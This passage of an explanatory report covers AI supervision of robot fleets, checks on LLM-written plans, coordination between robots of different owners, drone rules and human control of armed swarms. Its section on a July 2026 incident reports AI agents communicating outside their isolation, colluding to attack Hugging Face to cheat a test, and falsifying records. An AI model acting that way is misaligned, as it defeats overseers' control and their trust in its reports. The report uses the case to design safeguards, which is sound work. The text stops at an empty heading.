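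7. If something goes wrong, the model receives a report and can write a new plan.

A small model took an average of 9.5 seconds per mission to do its share of this work, and a large one took 31.6 seconds. Both are fast enough to assign deliveries but far too slow to avoid a collision. Language models are also poorly suited to planning routes, since earlier researchers found that they failed to plan collision-free routes through test rooms and mazes.

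Step 5 provides most of the protection against bad plans. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance*, a 2026 paper on industrial robot teams, lists ways a plausible plan can be wrong. A robot may lack the ability or the battery charge for its task, two robots may need the same tool, or the steps may be in an impossible order. Ordinary software can test for all of these if it has the necessary data. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) describes a checker that works out the robots' paths and returns any conflicts to the language models, which then revise the plan. Its experiments used a driving simulator and small Crazyflie drones.

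Tuzov and colleagues found that a plan can also be wrong when every line is valid. In three of 13 missions, the saved plan sent a second robot to a pickup that already had one. They wrote a rule that keeps the robot with the onward delivery and cancels the other. When two robots have the same drop-off point, another rule moves each robot's goal 75 centimetres to one side.

Some errors got past the checks. An operator asked for a column, but the model's plan placed the robots side by side in a line 4.5 metres wide. The plan was in the correct format, so the software accepted it and the robots formed the wrong shape. The mistake caused a problem only at the next order, when the route planner could not find a path for the formation.

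In another run, the route planner output the message "All agents arrived" while one of the robots in the original order was still at its starting point. During replanning, the software had dropped that robot from the list it used to check arrivals. The final chat record marked the mission as unsuccessful, but a supervisor who relied on the planner's message would have been misled. Tuzov and colleagues recommend separate lists of the robots the operator requested, those the system planned for, those it skipped and those it brought to their goals.

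### How well the planners work

*LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Borate, Rai B and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar system, CoMuRoS, on real machines. One language model acts as manager, and each robot has its own model, which writes a short program from a list of the robot's skills.

In the main experiment, a four-legged robot carried an object while a wheeled robot with an arm drove towards a bottle. When a person knocked the object off, a third robot detected the fall, and the manager wrote a new plan in which the robot with the arm picked the object up. The plan had the four-legged robot sit first, because the arm could not reach its back while it was standing. Both robots then resumed their original tasks.

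| Test | Robots | Result | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuzov and colleagues, plans on paper | None | 70.0 to 87.3% of plans passed with five locally run models | Wrong formation details or plan structure |
| Tuzov and colleagues, visits and deliveries | 20 simulated | All 13 selected missions completed | Duplicate pickups; four other missions ended one task short |
| Borate and colleagues, dropped object | 3 real | 9 of 10 | Wrong order of steps after replanning |
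| Borate and colleagues, carrying a ball | 4 real | 8 of 8, and 5 of 5 when a person had to help | None |
| Borate and colleagues, plans on paper | None; about 20 described | 91% judged correct with the best of eight models | About one plan in eleven judged wrong |

The perfect score in simulation is the least reliable figure in the table. Two of the 13 missions were repeats that replaced incomplete ones after the researchers had changed the software. Only nine or ten of the 20 robots moved more than half a metre in any mission. A delivery counted as complete if a robot appeared in the pickup zone and later in the drop-off zone, so the test did not measure cargo handling. On the simpler of the two missions, a fixed script without a language model finished in about 204 simulated seconds, compared with 252 and 260 for the two language models. A company whose jobs rarely change may do better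 with the script.

Borate and colleagues have better evidence because real objects fell and real robots recovered them, but they ran few trials. Nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. Their test with about 20 robots used only written descriptions, so neither team has shown a language model running a large fleet of real robots.

Small changes in the set-up can also matter more than the choice of model. When Tuzov and colleagues forced one local model to answer in the required format, the share of its plans that passed fell from 87.3 to 19.1 per cent. The same change raised another model's share from 70.0 to 77.7 per cent. A company should therefore repeat its tests after any change to the model or its settings, even one the supplier calls minor.

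### Adviser, dispatcher or sole supervisor

How much harm a wrong plan can do depends on the authority the company gives to the AI supervisor.

When an AI system acts as an adviser, it makes recommendations and a person gives the orders. Amazon's Project Eluna works this way. A manager can ask where to move staff to avoid a bottleneck, and the program makes a recommendation based on past and current data from the building. Amazon announced a pilot at a Tennessee warehouse for late 2025, starting with sorting, but the announcement contains no measured results.

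A manager can catch an adviser's bad recommendations by checking them against what they already know, for example that two of the workers it suggests moving have never used the sorting machine. Omissions are harder to catch. If the adviser doesn't report a growing jam, the manager will notice it only by watching the floor or the dashboards, which is the work the adviser was supposed to reduce.

When the AI supervisor acts as a dispatcher, it gives the orders and a person can veto them. The person can catch errors that are visible in the order itself, such as a wrong aisle. In the wrong-formation case, a drawing of the planned shape would probably have been enough for the person to catch the error. But the person cannot catch an error in data that the screen leaves out, and any veto gives less protection as orders come faster.

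Scott Dresser of Amazon Robotics compared DeepFleet to a traffic management system for a congested city (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). A human supervisor could not veto every turn the robots make, but a veto can work for a few important kinds of order, such as closing an aisle or sending robots into an area where people are working.

When an AI is the only supervisor, it runs the fleet and refers only the cases it cannot settle to a person. In CoMuRoS, for example, a ball missed its box and none of the robots could pick it up, so the manager program asked a person to put the ball in the box. The robots then delivered it.

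This arrangement depends on the program detecting that it needs help. The false arrival message in the simulation would not have led to a request, because the message indicated no problem. People can find such errors only afterwards, from complaints, damage or random checks. Suppose that the AI supervisor makes 1,000 decisions a day and 1 per cent are wrong. Someone who checks 50 decisions a day at random has a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one error on the first day, and a 95 per cent chance within six days. Random checks can therefore reveal a recurring fault within a week, but by then the fault will already have misdirected some robots.

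As with levels of automation, the program's role can vary by decision. It might reroute robots around a spill without asking, but need approval to restart a robot that has hit something.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

Using one AI system to check another requires no extra staff, but both may make the same mistakes, particularly if the robots and their supervisor use the same model.

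Suppose that the robots' model makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. An independent checker that misses 5 per cent of mistakes lets 10 through. A checker that shares the model and repeats half of the mistakes lets those 100 through, plus 5 per cent of the other 100, for a total of 105. It catches nearly half of the mistakes, which may look respectable in a trial, but it lets through more than ten times as many as the independent checker.

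Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Shared wrong answers are dangerous when one model checks another, because two different wrong answers would at least reveal a disagreement. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that it could weaken the use of AI to oversee AI.

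In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence of shared misconceptions than it looks, because Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. The errors of two programs that answered "50 per cent" to every question would have a correlation of 1, even if the programs shared no particular misconception.

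All of these results come from written questions, mostly given to models that have since been replaced by newer ones. A company cannot use them to estimate how often two models will both mistake a glass door for an open passage. The company can measure this itself by collecting cases where the robots' model was wrong and counting how many the proposed checker catches.

A checker that works differently from a language model is safer than a second language model. A program that calculates whether a robot fits through a gap will have its own faults, but it is unlikely to repeat a language model's misreading of an instruction. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe a system in which trained models propose actions, a rules program can refuse them, and the final decision rests on tested physical calculations. A person can override the system. They argue that control requires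 a check that can refuse an action, and that instructing a model to be careful does not count as one. The argument is sound, but they work for the company that developed GURU, and the system has coordinated teams of 200 aircraft only in simulation.

For a robot fleet, the fixed limits could include a maximum speed near people, closed areas and a minimum battery charge for each trip. They should be in software that the AI supervisor cannot change. But they cover only the dangers their designers thought of, and an order can satisfy all of them without being what the operator wanted. The robots that formed a line instead of a column could have stayed within every such limit.

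### Unclear orders and unread approvals

An operator might type "clear aisle 4" to get the robots out of an inspector's way, but the planner could take it as an order to remove the shelves. With one robot, the operator would probably see the mistake after the first shelf. If the planner sends 60 robots, 60 shelves may be moving before anyone reacts, and other orders may depend on where those shelves were.

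The software can reduce this risk by showing the plan before it starts, including the number of robots and what they will change. A mistaken order is easy to spot when it is displayed as "Move 60 shelves out of aisle 4". If an order is not urgent, the software can also send two robots first and wait a minute before sending the rest.

It is also useful to limit how many robots the planner can move without approval, but the limit has to apply to the total moved within a period. Otherwise the planner could split a large order into several small ones that each stay below the limit, even without intending to avoid it.

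Approval only helps if the supervisor considers each order. If one order in 200 is wrong and a supervisor approves 100 an hour, a bad one arrives about every two hours. After a few weeks without an incident, many people would approve by habit, which is the over-trust Bradshaw and colleagues warned about. A more accurate planner makes the habit harder to resist, because bad orders become rarer.

The company can test how well its supervisors check orders by occasionally showing them a wrong one that the software will never carry out. A supervisor who approves 12 out of 20 such orders is catching only 40 per cent of errors of that kind. The best remedy is usually to ask for fewer approvals. Someone who receives five important requests an hour can look at the map before answering each one, which is hardly possible with a hundred.

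### The July 2026 agent incident

The best-documented case of AI systems coordinating against their operators' intentions involved software, not robots. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large hacking test on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

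The incident is most relevant to the AI supervisor, which is also a software agent and may have access to passwords, networks and a whole fleet. A company can limit what the supervisor can do if it pursues the wrong goal by giving it only a short list of permitted commands. The company should also test that limit, and any separation between agents, by trying to get round them, because the agents in the incident found a way to communicate that OpenAI had not enabled.

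METR also found little evidence that having many agents is a safeguard. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their tasks but joined to help the group's wider effort to cheat the test. Ten AI supervisors that can communicate with each other may therefore provide much less protection than ten that judge independently.

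Unintended faults in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks. Robot fleets get impossible jobs too, such as collecting a parcel that somebody has already taken. If the software rewards only completed jobs, an AI supervisor has a reason to complete them improperly or falsely report them as complete. CoMuRoS has a category for infeasible tasks, and a company should count a correct report that a job cannot be done as a good result.

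The investigators had about 1,300 very long records and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, although METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in OpenAI's test. About 7 per cent of the records contained small passages that the agents had falsified. A fleet's logs should therefore go to a system that the AI supervisor cannot write to, and the robots' positions should come from sensors as well as from the supervisor's account.

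Other parts of the incident are less relevant to robots. The agents were taking a hacking test, so they had the skills and instructions to break into software, whereas a typical warehouse robot carries out a few fixed commands. Robots also take time to travel, run out of battery and cannot be copied instantly. Nguyen and colleagues note that a humanoid needs fast onboard software to control its balance, while planning can tolerate network delays. A remote AI supervisor might send such a robot to the wrong place, but it would not normally control each step. This protection weakens if the supervisor can also install new software on the robots.

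Robots are, however, harder to stop safely than programs, since one may be holding a load above someone's head when the order arrives.

TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that, after the incident, OpenAI said it would isolate its agents more strictly, monitor their reasoning more closely and pause some activity when staff cannot quickly explain a security alert. A fleet operator can apply the last rule by disconnecting the AI supervisor and letting the robots finish their current jobs, but people then have to handle all the requests again. In the example with 200 robots, four supervisors are enough with the AI's help but can handle at most 133 robots without it, so the company has to be ready to park the other 67.

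## Sharing space with robots under other management

A company can order its own robots to park, but not another company's. In a hospital, a contractor's cleaning robots may use the same corridors as a supplier's robots that deliver medicines. Delivery drones from rival companies may fly over the same suburb. On the road, even robotaxis from the same company sometimes block one another, and those from different companies have no shared control room to clear a blockage.

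A head-on deadlock in a corridor is harder to clear when the robots have different owners, because both supervisors might back their robots out at once, or each might wait for the other. The companies could link their control systems in pairs, but the number of links would grow much faster than the number of companies.

Owners can keep their robots in separate areas, agree on fixed right-of-way rules, join a common traffic service, or let the robots negotiate directly.

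### Separate areas

Keeping each swarm in its own area needs the least cooperation. DARPA's teams did this in the final OFFSET exercise. On 15 November 2021, the agency unexpectedly told its two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, that their swarms would work at the same time. The teams ran three joint shifts on 17 and 18 November. According to Adams and colleagues, each team had half of the mock town, and Raytheon's took the half nearer its control building.

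DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) calls this "combined collaborative operations" with more than 300 robots. Dividing the town probably made it possible to combine two different systems within two days, but it also means the shifts provide little evidence of how two swarms would operate in the same street.

The Raytheon team also separated drones within its own swarm. Its mission plans sent groups to different regions, and the commander could release each region's group separately, which reduced the risk of collisions on the way to and from the launch area.

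Keeping each owner's robots in a separate area wastes more space as the number of owners grows. Suppose a site is 400 metres wide and every drone must stay 10 metres from any boundary between owners to allow for position errors. Two owners lose a strip 20 metres wide, or 5 per cent of the site. Eight owners in parallel strips have seven boundaries and lose 35 per cent. Separation also fails where all the owners' robots need the same place, such as a lift.

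### Rules, services and negotiation

Fixed right-of-way rules work without the robots exchanging messages. A site's managers could decide, for example, that robots leaving a lift go before robots entering it. But each robot has to detect the other and recognise which rule applies, and simple rules don't resolve every situation. If four robots reach a crossing together and each gives way to the one on its right, none of them moves.

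A common traffic service collects every owner's plans, checks them for conflicts and decides which robot waits. Each owner needs only one link, to the service, but every owner then depends on the service's network and operators.

In direct negotiation, the two robots decide between themselves which one backs out. The first might report that backing out of the corridor would delay it by 30 seconds, and the second that it would lose only 10, so the second backs out. This requires a common message format and an incentive for honest reporting. If the second robot's maker programs it to claim 60 seconds every time, the first robot always backs out, and each meeting causes a delay of 30 seconds instead of 10.

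| Arrangement | What the owners must agree on or share | If messages stop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate areas | A boundary | Nothing changes |
| Right-of-way rules | The rules | The rules still work if the robots can detect one another |
| Common traffic service | Plans and positions | The robots need a fallback rule |
| Direct negotiation | A message format and a way to compare claims | The robots need a fallback rule |

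Most sites will need a mixture of methods. A hospital might give the cleaning robots the corridors at night, use a traffic service for the lifts, and fall back on a simple right-of-way rule when the network fails.

### VDA 5050 and Open-RMF

A factory that buys mobile robots from three makers often gets three control programs as well. VDA 5050, an interface published by the German car industry's association (VDA), standardises the messages between the robots and the control program. It is meant to let one program command all the robots.

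The control program sends each robot an order, which lists the points on its route and any actions to perform there, such as picking up a load. The program can release the route in stages. If a route has eight points and another robot is using the crossing after the fourth, the program releases only the first four. The robot waits at the fourth point until the program releases more, and it needs no information about the other robot. Along the way, it reports its position, battery charge, load and errors.

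This works well when one organisation controls everything, but it does not help if the cleaning contractor and the medicine supplier each keep their own control program. Both could follow VDA 5050 perfectly and still send their robots into the same corridor from opposite ends.

Open-RMF, free software that grew out of work for hospitals in Singapore, coordinates robot fleets under different management. Each fleet keeps its own control program, and a translating program called a fleet adapter connects it to a shared schedule. The adapters post each robot's planned route and timing. If two plans conflict, each adapter submits its fleet's preferred route, then alternatives that would make room for the other fleet. A program called the judge picks one combination. Whoever installs the system chooses the judge's rule, and the standard one favours plans that finish soonest.

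How well Open-RMF can coordinate fleets depends on how much control each fleet gives it. Some fleets accept new routes, some accept only orders to pause and resume, and others only report their positions. Other robots can plan around one fleet that only reports. But if two such fleets share a corridor, Open-RMF can detect that their robots are heading for each other but cannot stop them. A site owner should find out which kind of control a robot allows before buying it.

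### Two robots and one lift

Suppose robot A, which carries medicines, and robot B, a cleaner from another maker, are both on the ground floor of a hospital that uses Open-RMF. A is going to the third floor and B to the fifth. A small program called the lift manager stands between the fleets and the lift's controls.

1. A's adapter asks for the lift to come to the ground floor and open its doors. The request includes a session name, "A".
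2. The lift manager has no session open, so it records "A" and passes the request to the lift.
3. A second later, B's adapter asks for the same lift under the name "B". The manager ignores this request because session A is open. B waits, and its adapter keeps repeating the request.
4. The lift reports that it is on the ground floor with its doors open, in session A.
5. A's adapter lets the robot drive in. If A's fleet uses VDA 5050, its control program does this by releasing the point inside the lift.
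6. Once A is inside, its adapter asks for the third floor, still in session A.
7. The lift reports that it has arrived and its doors are open. A drives out, and its adapter ends the session.
8. The next request to reach the manager is one of B's repeats. The manager opens session B and sends the lift down.

The lift manager is a program that serves robots in order of arrival, so the person who installed it, not the robots or their two makers, set the rule for which robot goes first. Even if B had been carrying blood for an operation, it would have waited for A.

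Serving robots in order of arrival can also be unfair, because the basic lift manager keeps no queue. When A's session ends, B may lose the lift to a third robot whose first request arrives just before B repeats its own. If a newcomer competes for the lift every time and has an equal chance of getting it, B has a one in eight chance of losing three times in a row. If A breaks down inside the lift, its session stays open and blocks other robots, just as a broken robot's reservation can keep a corridor closed.

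A site owner, such as a hospital, can add a queue, a time limit and a ranking of urgent jobs, but it has to decide what counts as urgent. A vendor that can label its own deliveries urgent has an incentive to label all of them that way. The hospital should therefore assign the labels itself or give each vendor a fixed number of urgent labels per day.

Who is at fault in a collision is just as unsettled. If B drives into A at the lift door, the messages can show whose session was open, but not who should pay. B's adapter may have misread the session, the lift may have reported its doors open too early, or A may have stopped halfway out. A contract with each vendor should specify who hands over logs, who sets the clocks, and who pays when a broken-down robot keeps a lift out of service.

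### Drone traffic management

Drones can use a common traffic service in much the same way. Before a flight, the operating company books a volume of airspace for a certain period. In a step called strategic deconfliction, the service compares this with existing bookings and, if two overlap, one company has to change its route, height or time. During the flight, the service checks that the drone stays inside its volume and warns others if it leaves. This is called conformance monitoring.

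Large bookings are safe but wasteful. If a drone needs 20 seconds to cross a river and its owner books the crossing for ten minutes, the drone uses about 3 per cent of the booking. Shorter bookings would allow more flights, but a headwind could make a drone miss its slot. Serving whoever books first also favours companies with regular routes over those that fly on demand, such as a courier collecting a laboratory sample.

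If neighbouring companies use different services, the services must exchange their bookings. Otherwise both could give away the same airspace.

In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Transportation Security Administration proposed Part 108, a rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. NBAA's *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025) describes the existing system as a web of waivers and exemptions. Most flights under Part 108 would have to use an automated data service provider, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). A companion rule, Part 146, would require these providers to get an FAA certificate and a separate authorisation for each service, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*.

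It is less clear how much these services would help crewed aircraft. FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* says they could keep drones away from one another and from crewed aircraft. The Experimental Aircraft Association, in an analysis quoted by General Aviation News (2025), calls the traffic service "strictly a drone-to-drone service" that does not work with air traffic control technology. Both can be true if a provider adds other services, but pilots could not count on those additional services being available everywhere.

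### Who gives way in the air

Between drones and crewed aircraft, the proposal therefore relies heavily on right of way. As FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises it, a Part 108 drone would have right of way over a crewed aircraft unless the aircraft:

- is broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out, a standard transmitter, or by an approved alternative;
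- is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports;
- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- is over an area in the highest of five categories of population density.

More than half of roughly 3,100 public comments discussed this provision. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) points out that right of way has long depended on which aircraft can manoeuvre more easily. Many drones can stop in midair, which an aeroplane cannot do. The association also cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled pilots flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. Their chance of spotting a drone was far below 50 per cent, and well under 10 per cent for small hobby-type drones.

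Arithmetic supports the association on this point. FAA guidance on avoiding collisions allows a pilot 12.5 seconds to notice another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way. At 100 knots, an aeroplane covers about 640 metres in that time. At that distance, a drone one metre wide looks about as big as a one-millimetre dot at arm's length.

Other pilots' groups object for similar reasons. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) warns that many provisions "severely endanger" low-flying crewed aircraft. Crop sprayers, rescue helicopters and seaplanes often fly low and far from Class B or C airspace. AOPA wants every Part 108 drone to be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, and thinks drone companies should pay for this because they are the newcomers. The proposal would require this ability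 only in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, objects that such equipment would add weight and complexity without always bringing a matching gain in safety, according to Autonomy Global's *Rulemaking Watch*. The trade association AUVSI prefers several layers of protection, including limits on where drones fly and procedures for pausing a flight. Many commenters would rather have crewed aircraft carry transmitters at low altitude, perhaps cheap portable ones. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but decided against proposing it because of the cost.

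The proposal is weakest when a crop-spraying aeroplane without a transmitter meets a drone that can detect only transmitters. The pilot has to give way to a drone that is nearly invisible. The rule would determine who was at fault after a collision but would do little to prevent one. Either a sensor on the drone or a transmitter on the aeroplane would let the drone detect the aeroplane, but the sensor would still work if a transmitter failed or a hill blocked its signal.

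A failed transmitter would also change who has right of way without the pilot knowing. When the FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks in January 2026, it asked whether portable devices could warn their users of a fault. The final rule has been under review at the White House since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The article also mentions a Government Accountability Office report that found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

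Europe manages airspace shared by drones and crewed aircraft through U-space, a system that has applied since January 2023 in areas that individual countries designate. Drone operators there must use certified services that identify drones in flight, show restricted areas, authorise flights and report nearby traffic. In designated areas without air traffic control, pilots of crewed aircraft must make their position electronically visible to these services. Where controllers manage the airspace, they can close parts of it to drones when a crewed aircraft needs to pass.

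In principle, then, no aircraft flies in U-space without transmitting its position, but glider and light-aircraft pilots have to carry equipment to enter the designated areas. U-space also sets the order of priority, which Open-RMF leaves to the installer. Flights for purposes such as policing and medical emergencies get authorisation first, and requests of equal priority are handled in order of arrival.

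### Who should run the traffic service

Indoors, the site owner is usually the best choice to coordinate robots from different vendors. A hospital loses money and time whenever anybody's robots block a lift, and it can remove a vendor that ignores the rules. Few hospitals have the staff to run the coordination software, so most would hire a specialist. Hospitals should still set the priorities themselves and avoid hiring a company that also supplies some of the robots.

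Streets and airspace have no comparable owner. A public authority can require everyone to take part and has no fleet to favour, but it may be slow to change a system that companies depend on. Private providers can compete on price and adapt faster. In Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, Amit Ganjoo of ANRA, which provides drone traffic management, calls Part 146 "the missing regulatory link" because it makes providers accountable. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable, since a company can hardly trust its drones to a provider that nobody checks.

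The cost can be charged to each flight, each company or the public. A charge per flight is fair to small companies but tempts them to save money by booking fewer, larger volumes. A high joining fee keeps newcomers out. AOPA complains that crewed aviation pays fees and taxes into the federal Aviation Trust Fund while drone companies have not had to, so paying for drone services out of that fund would be hard to defend to pilots.

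Under the American proposal, a drone company could act as its own data service provider. It would then not have to pay a rival for the service, and would lose little by this if it flies alone over farmland. But a drone company that also provides the service to others over a busy suburb could see where and when its competitors fly and book the best routes before they do. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the US transport department, told a drone industry event that the transport secretary does not want the rule to protect incumbents, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

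Separating the data helps. A traffic service needs to know which volume of space is taken and for how long, but not the customer's name or the parcel's contents. Staff who sell deliveries should have no access to other companies' bookings.

Regulators or site owners can also check the records for favouritism. Suppose a provider delays 5 per cent of 1,000 requests from its own fleet and 8 per cent of 1,000 from a rival's. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times. The rival may fly at busier hours, so the next step is to compare requests for the same routes at the same times. These checks are possible only if the provider has to record every refusal and delay, with the reason, and let someone outside the company read the log.

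## Keeping human command of armed swarms

The decisions that people can keep or hand over to an armed swarm include what to attack. An officer who orders twenty drones to stop a supply convoy can choose every target, or set the task and leave the rest to the drones. A person can make five decisions between the order and the explosion.

| Decision | Example | What the drones do if nobody makes it |
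|---|---|---|
| Area | A stretch of road between two bridges, for the next 30 minutes | Search as far as their batteries allow |
| Target type | Military trucks, but no buses or ambulances | Attack whatever their software ranks highest |
| Individual target | The third truck, which carries ammunition | Pick trucks and divide them among themselves |
| Timing | Once the truck has left the village | Attack as soon as one of them is in position |
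| Abort | A school bus has pulled up behind the truck | Carry on |

The officer can settle the first two decisions hours before launch, with a map and a legal adviser. The other three depend on what is happening on the road at that moment, so they usually need a working radio link. If jamming cuts the link, the officer loses all three, and only the limits already stored in the drones still apply.

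Diplomats call a weapon a lethal autonomous weapons system if nobody chooses its individual targets. A drone that a pilot steers on to a target does not qualify, however good its software is. The person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains.

### Six seconds per target

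Suppose the swarm finds 20 possible targets and the drones have to attack within two minutes. A person who has to approve each target has six seconds to look at the picture, check the map, look for bystanders and decide, or three seconds if there are 40 targets.

If a proper look takes 20 seconds, one person can judge only six of the 20 in time. There are three ways to judge them all, or to avoid having to:

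- **Add people.** The 20 targets need 400 seconds of attention, so four people could share them.
- **Make the drones wait.** If they circle for 6 minutes and 40 seconds, one person can finish, but the drones use up battery and the enemy has longer to shoot at them.
- **Attack less.** The officer can limit the attack to the six targets that somebody has judged.

Approving targets in groups also saves time. With four groups of five trucks, the person has 30 seconds per group. But this works only if each group is what it appears to be, because approving a military column also approves any civilian truck that has joined it.

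The pictures also go out of date. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 67 metres in six seconds and 1.3 kilometres in two minutes. If all 20 pictures were taken at the start of the two minutes, the last approval concerns a place that the truck left almost two minutes earlier. The drone should therefore send a new picture just before it attacks, although the link may be least reliable then.

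If jamming blocks a quarter of the messages in each direction, a request and its answer both get through 56 per cent of the time, so about 11 of the 20 approvals arrive at the first attempt. The officer has to decide before launch whether the other nine drones hold fire or attack anyway. If they hold fire, an enemy can protect its trucks with a jammer, but if they attack, the jamming has caused them to do so without human approval.

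Aborting an attack is harder still, because the message has to reach every drone. If each of 20 drones has a 90 per cent chance of receiving it in time, the chance that all of them do is 12 per cent. Drones that need a regular signal to continue would break off when they lost contact, but a jammer could then stop the whole attack. In *A review of human swarm interaction* (2026), Barca, who works for Australia's defence science agency, describes delay as a major problem for defence because opponents often jam radio channels. Barca also considers meaningful human control of swarms a significant unsolved challenge.

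### What a swarm can change after launch

An officer who fires five separate missiles at five trucks knows which missile is going where, but drones in a swarm share what they see and can redistribute the targets among themselves. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, in service for more than 20 years, can already divide targets by priority within a salvo, according to The Straits Times. Human command becomes harder the more the drones can change.

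Suppose an officer approves a drone with a small warhead to attack a truck in a farmyard. The enemy shoots the drone down, and four minutes later the swarm's replacement arrives with a warhead three times as large. By then a family has come out of the farmhouse. The officer approved an attack on the truck but did not consider the larger warhead or the family. An approval should therefore cover a particular target, place and size of warhead, and it should expire. If a replacement drone's attack would fall outside those limits, it should need a new approval.

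Replacing lost drones can also defeat an order to stop. If the officer recalls a drone because a bus has appeared, badly designed software may treat the drone as lost and give its target to a neighbour. The officer needs separate commands for recalling a drone and for removing a target from the whole swarm's list.

When drones share information, one drone's mistake can look like a confirmed fact. If one drone misidentifies a tractor as a rocket launcher and sends that identification to four others, the officer's screen may show five drones reporting a launcher, although only one drone's camera recorded the object. The display should show how many drones have identified the object independently.

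The most important question for a supplier is whether the swarm can add targets after launch. When an officer chooses ten trucks and ten drones divide them up, the software decides only which drone hits which truck. If the drones can also attack an eleventh truck that one of them finds on the way, the software is choosing what to destroy.

### What armed forces are using

Even a small drone today can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it follows a pre-planned path, according to an Economist article in The Straits Times. This explains much of the interest in swarms and why suppliers advertise the number of drones per person. The evidence behind their numbers varies widely.

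Ukrainian companies have the best claim that their swarms have been used in combat, though only on a small scale. In September 2025, three drones using software from the Ukrainian firm Swarmer reportedly had their first success. A single operator used one drone to find a target, and the other two then bombed it automatically. Swarmer says it has since tested swarms of up to 25, but a test does not show how a swarm that size would perform under jamming.

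Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, leaves more to the operator. The drones fly by themselves to an area chosen in advance and circle there, staying in contact by radio, until the operator identifies targets and tells them to strike. A soldier in Ukraine's National Guard told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults. He has used the system himself but is not an independent tester.

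In March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian attacks by 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Economist suggests swarms may have played a role, but hundreds of individually piloted drones would look much the same from the ground.

The evidence for China's Atlas system is much weaker. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes footage that the state broadcaster CCTV showed on 25 March. Each launch vehicle reportedly carries 48 drones, and one command vehicle can reportedly manage up to 96. In the demonstration, Atlas supposedly identified a command vehicle among three similar-looking targets, then launched drones that hit it. The article notes that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts linked to the state. Even if the footage is genuine, a test with three targets on a range is weak evidence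 of how Atlas would perform on a battlefield with civilians.

In January 2026, the Pentagon released a video from the Swarm Forge programme that shows several small drones using Auterion's Nemyx software to hit targets in quick succession. The operator selects a target and the software carries out the rest of the attack. The video shows real drones, but the Pentagon chose what to film.

The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a larger American effort, a competition worth up to $100 million for software that turns spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for a mixed fleet of vehicles. According to Breaking Defense (2026), each drone now needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks, while the new software should let one service member without special training direct a whole group.

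On 19 November 2026, the Pentagon said that this work was moving ahead. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the entries live, assessing whether they reduced the operator's workload and worked with many kinds of vehicle. Companies that do well can go straight on to contracts for large-scale use. The department will publish results after the competition, so the announcement does not show that one person can already command such a fleet in combat.

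Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led one of the offices behind the competition, called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said this person must always understand what the system is doing and why. He also wants to act faster. These aims conflict whenever the operator needs more time to understand the system than the attack allows. The launch announcement does not specify which of the five decisions the operator would make, and a low workload is not enough to tell, since an operator who approves everything without looking also has very little work.

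| System | Group under one person | Who chooses individual targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer | One scout and two bombers | The operator, using the scout | Press report of combat use; the company claims tests with 25 |
| Pasika | Not published | The operator | Company description and one soldier's account |
| Nemyx in Swarm Forge | Several small drones | The operator | Official video |
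| Atlas | Up to 96 drones | Apparently the software | State television only |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | A mixed fleet, as a goal | Not specified | Official announcements; results still to come |

Barca mentions that one person has supervised a mixed swarm of 174 ground and air vehicles. This is evidence that people can direct large swarms, as is DARPA's exercise, which used printed tags as targets. It does not measure how many lethal decisions one person can make well, which is probably a much smaller number.

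### What meaningful human control requires

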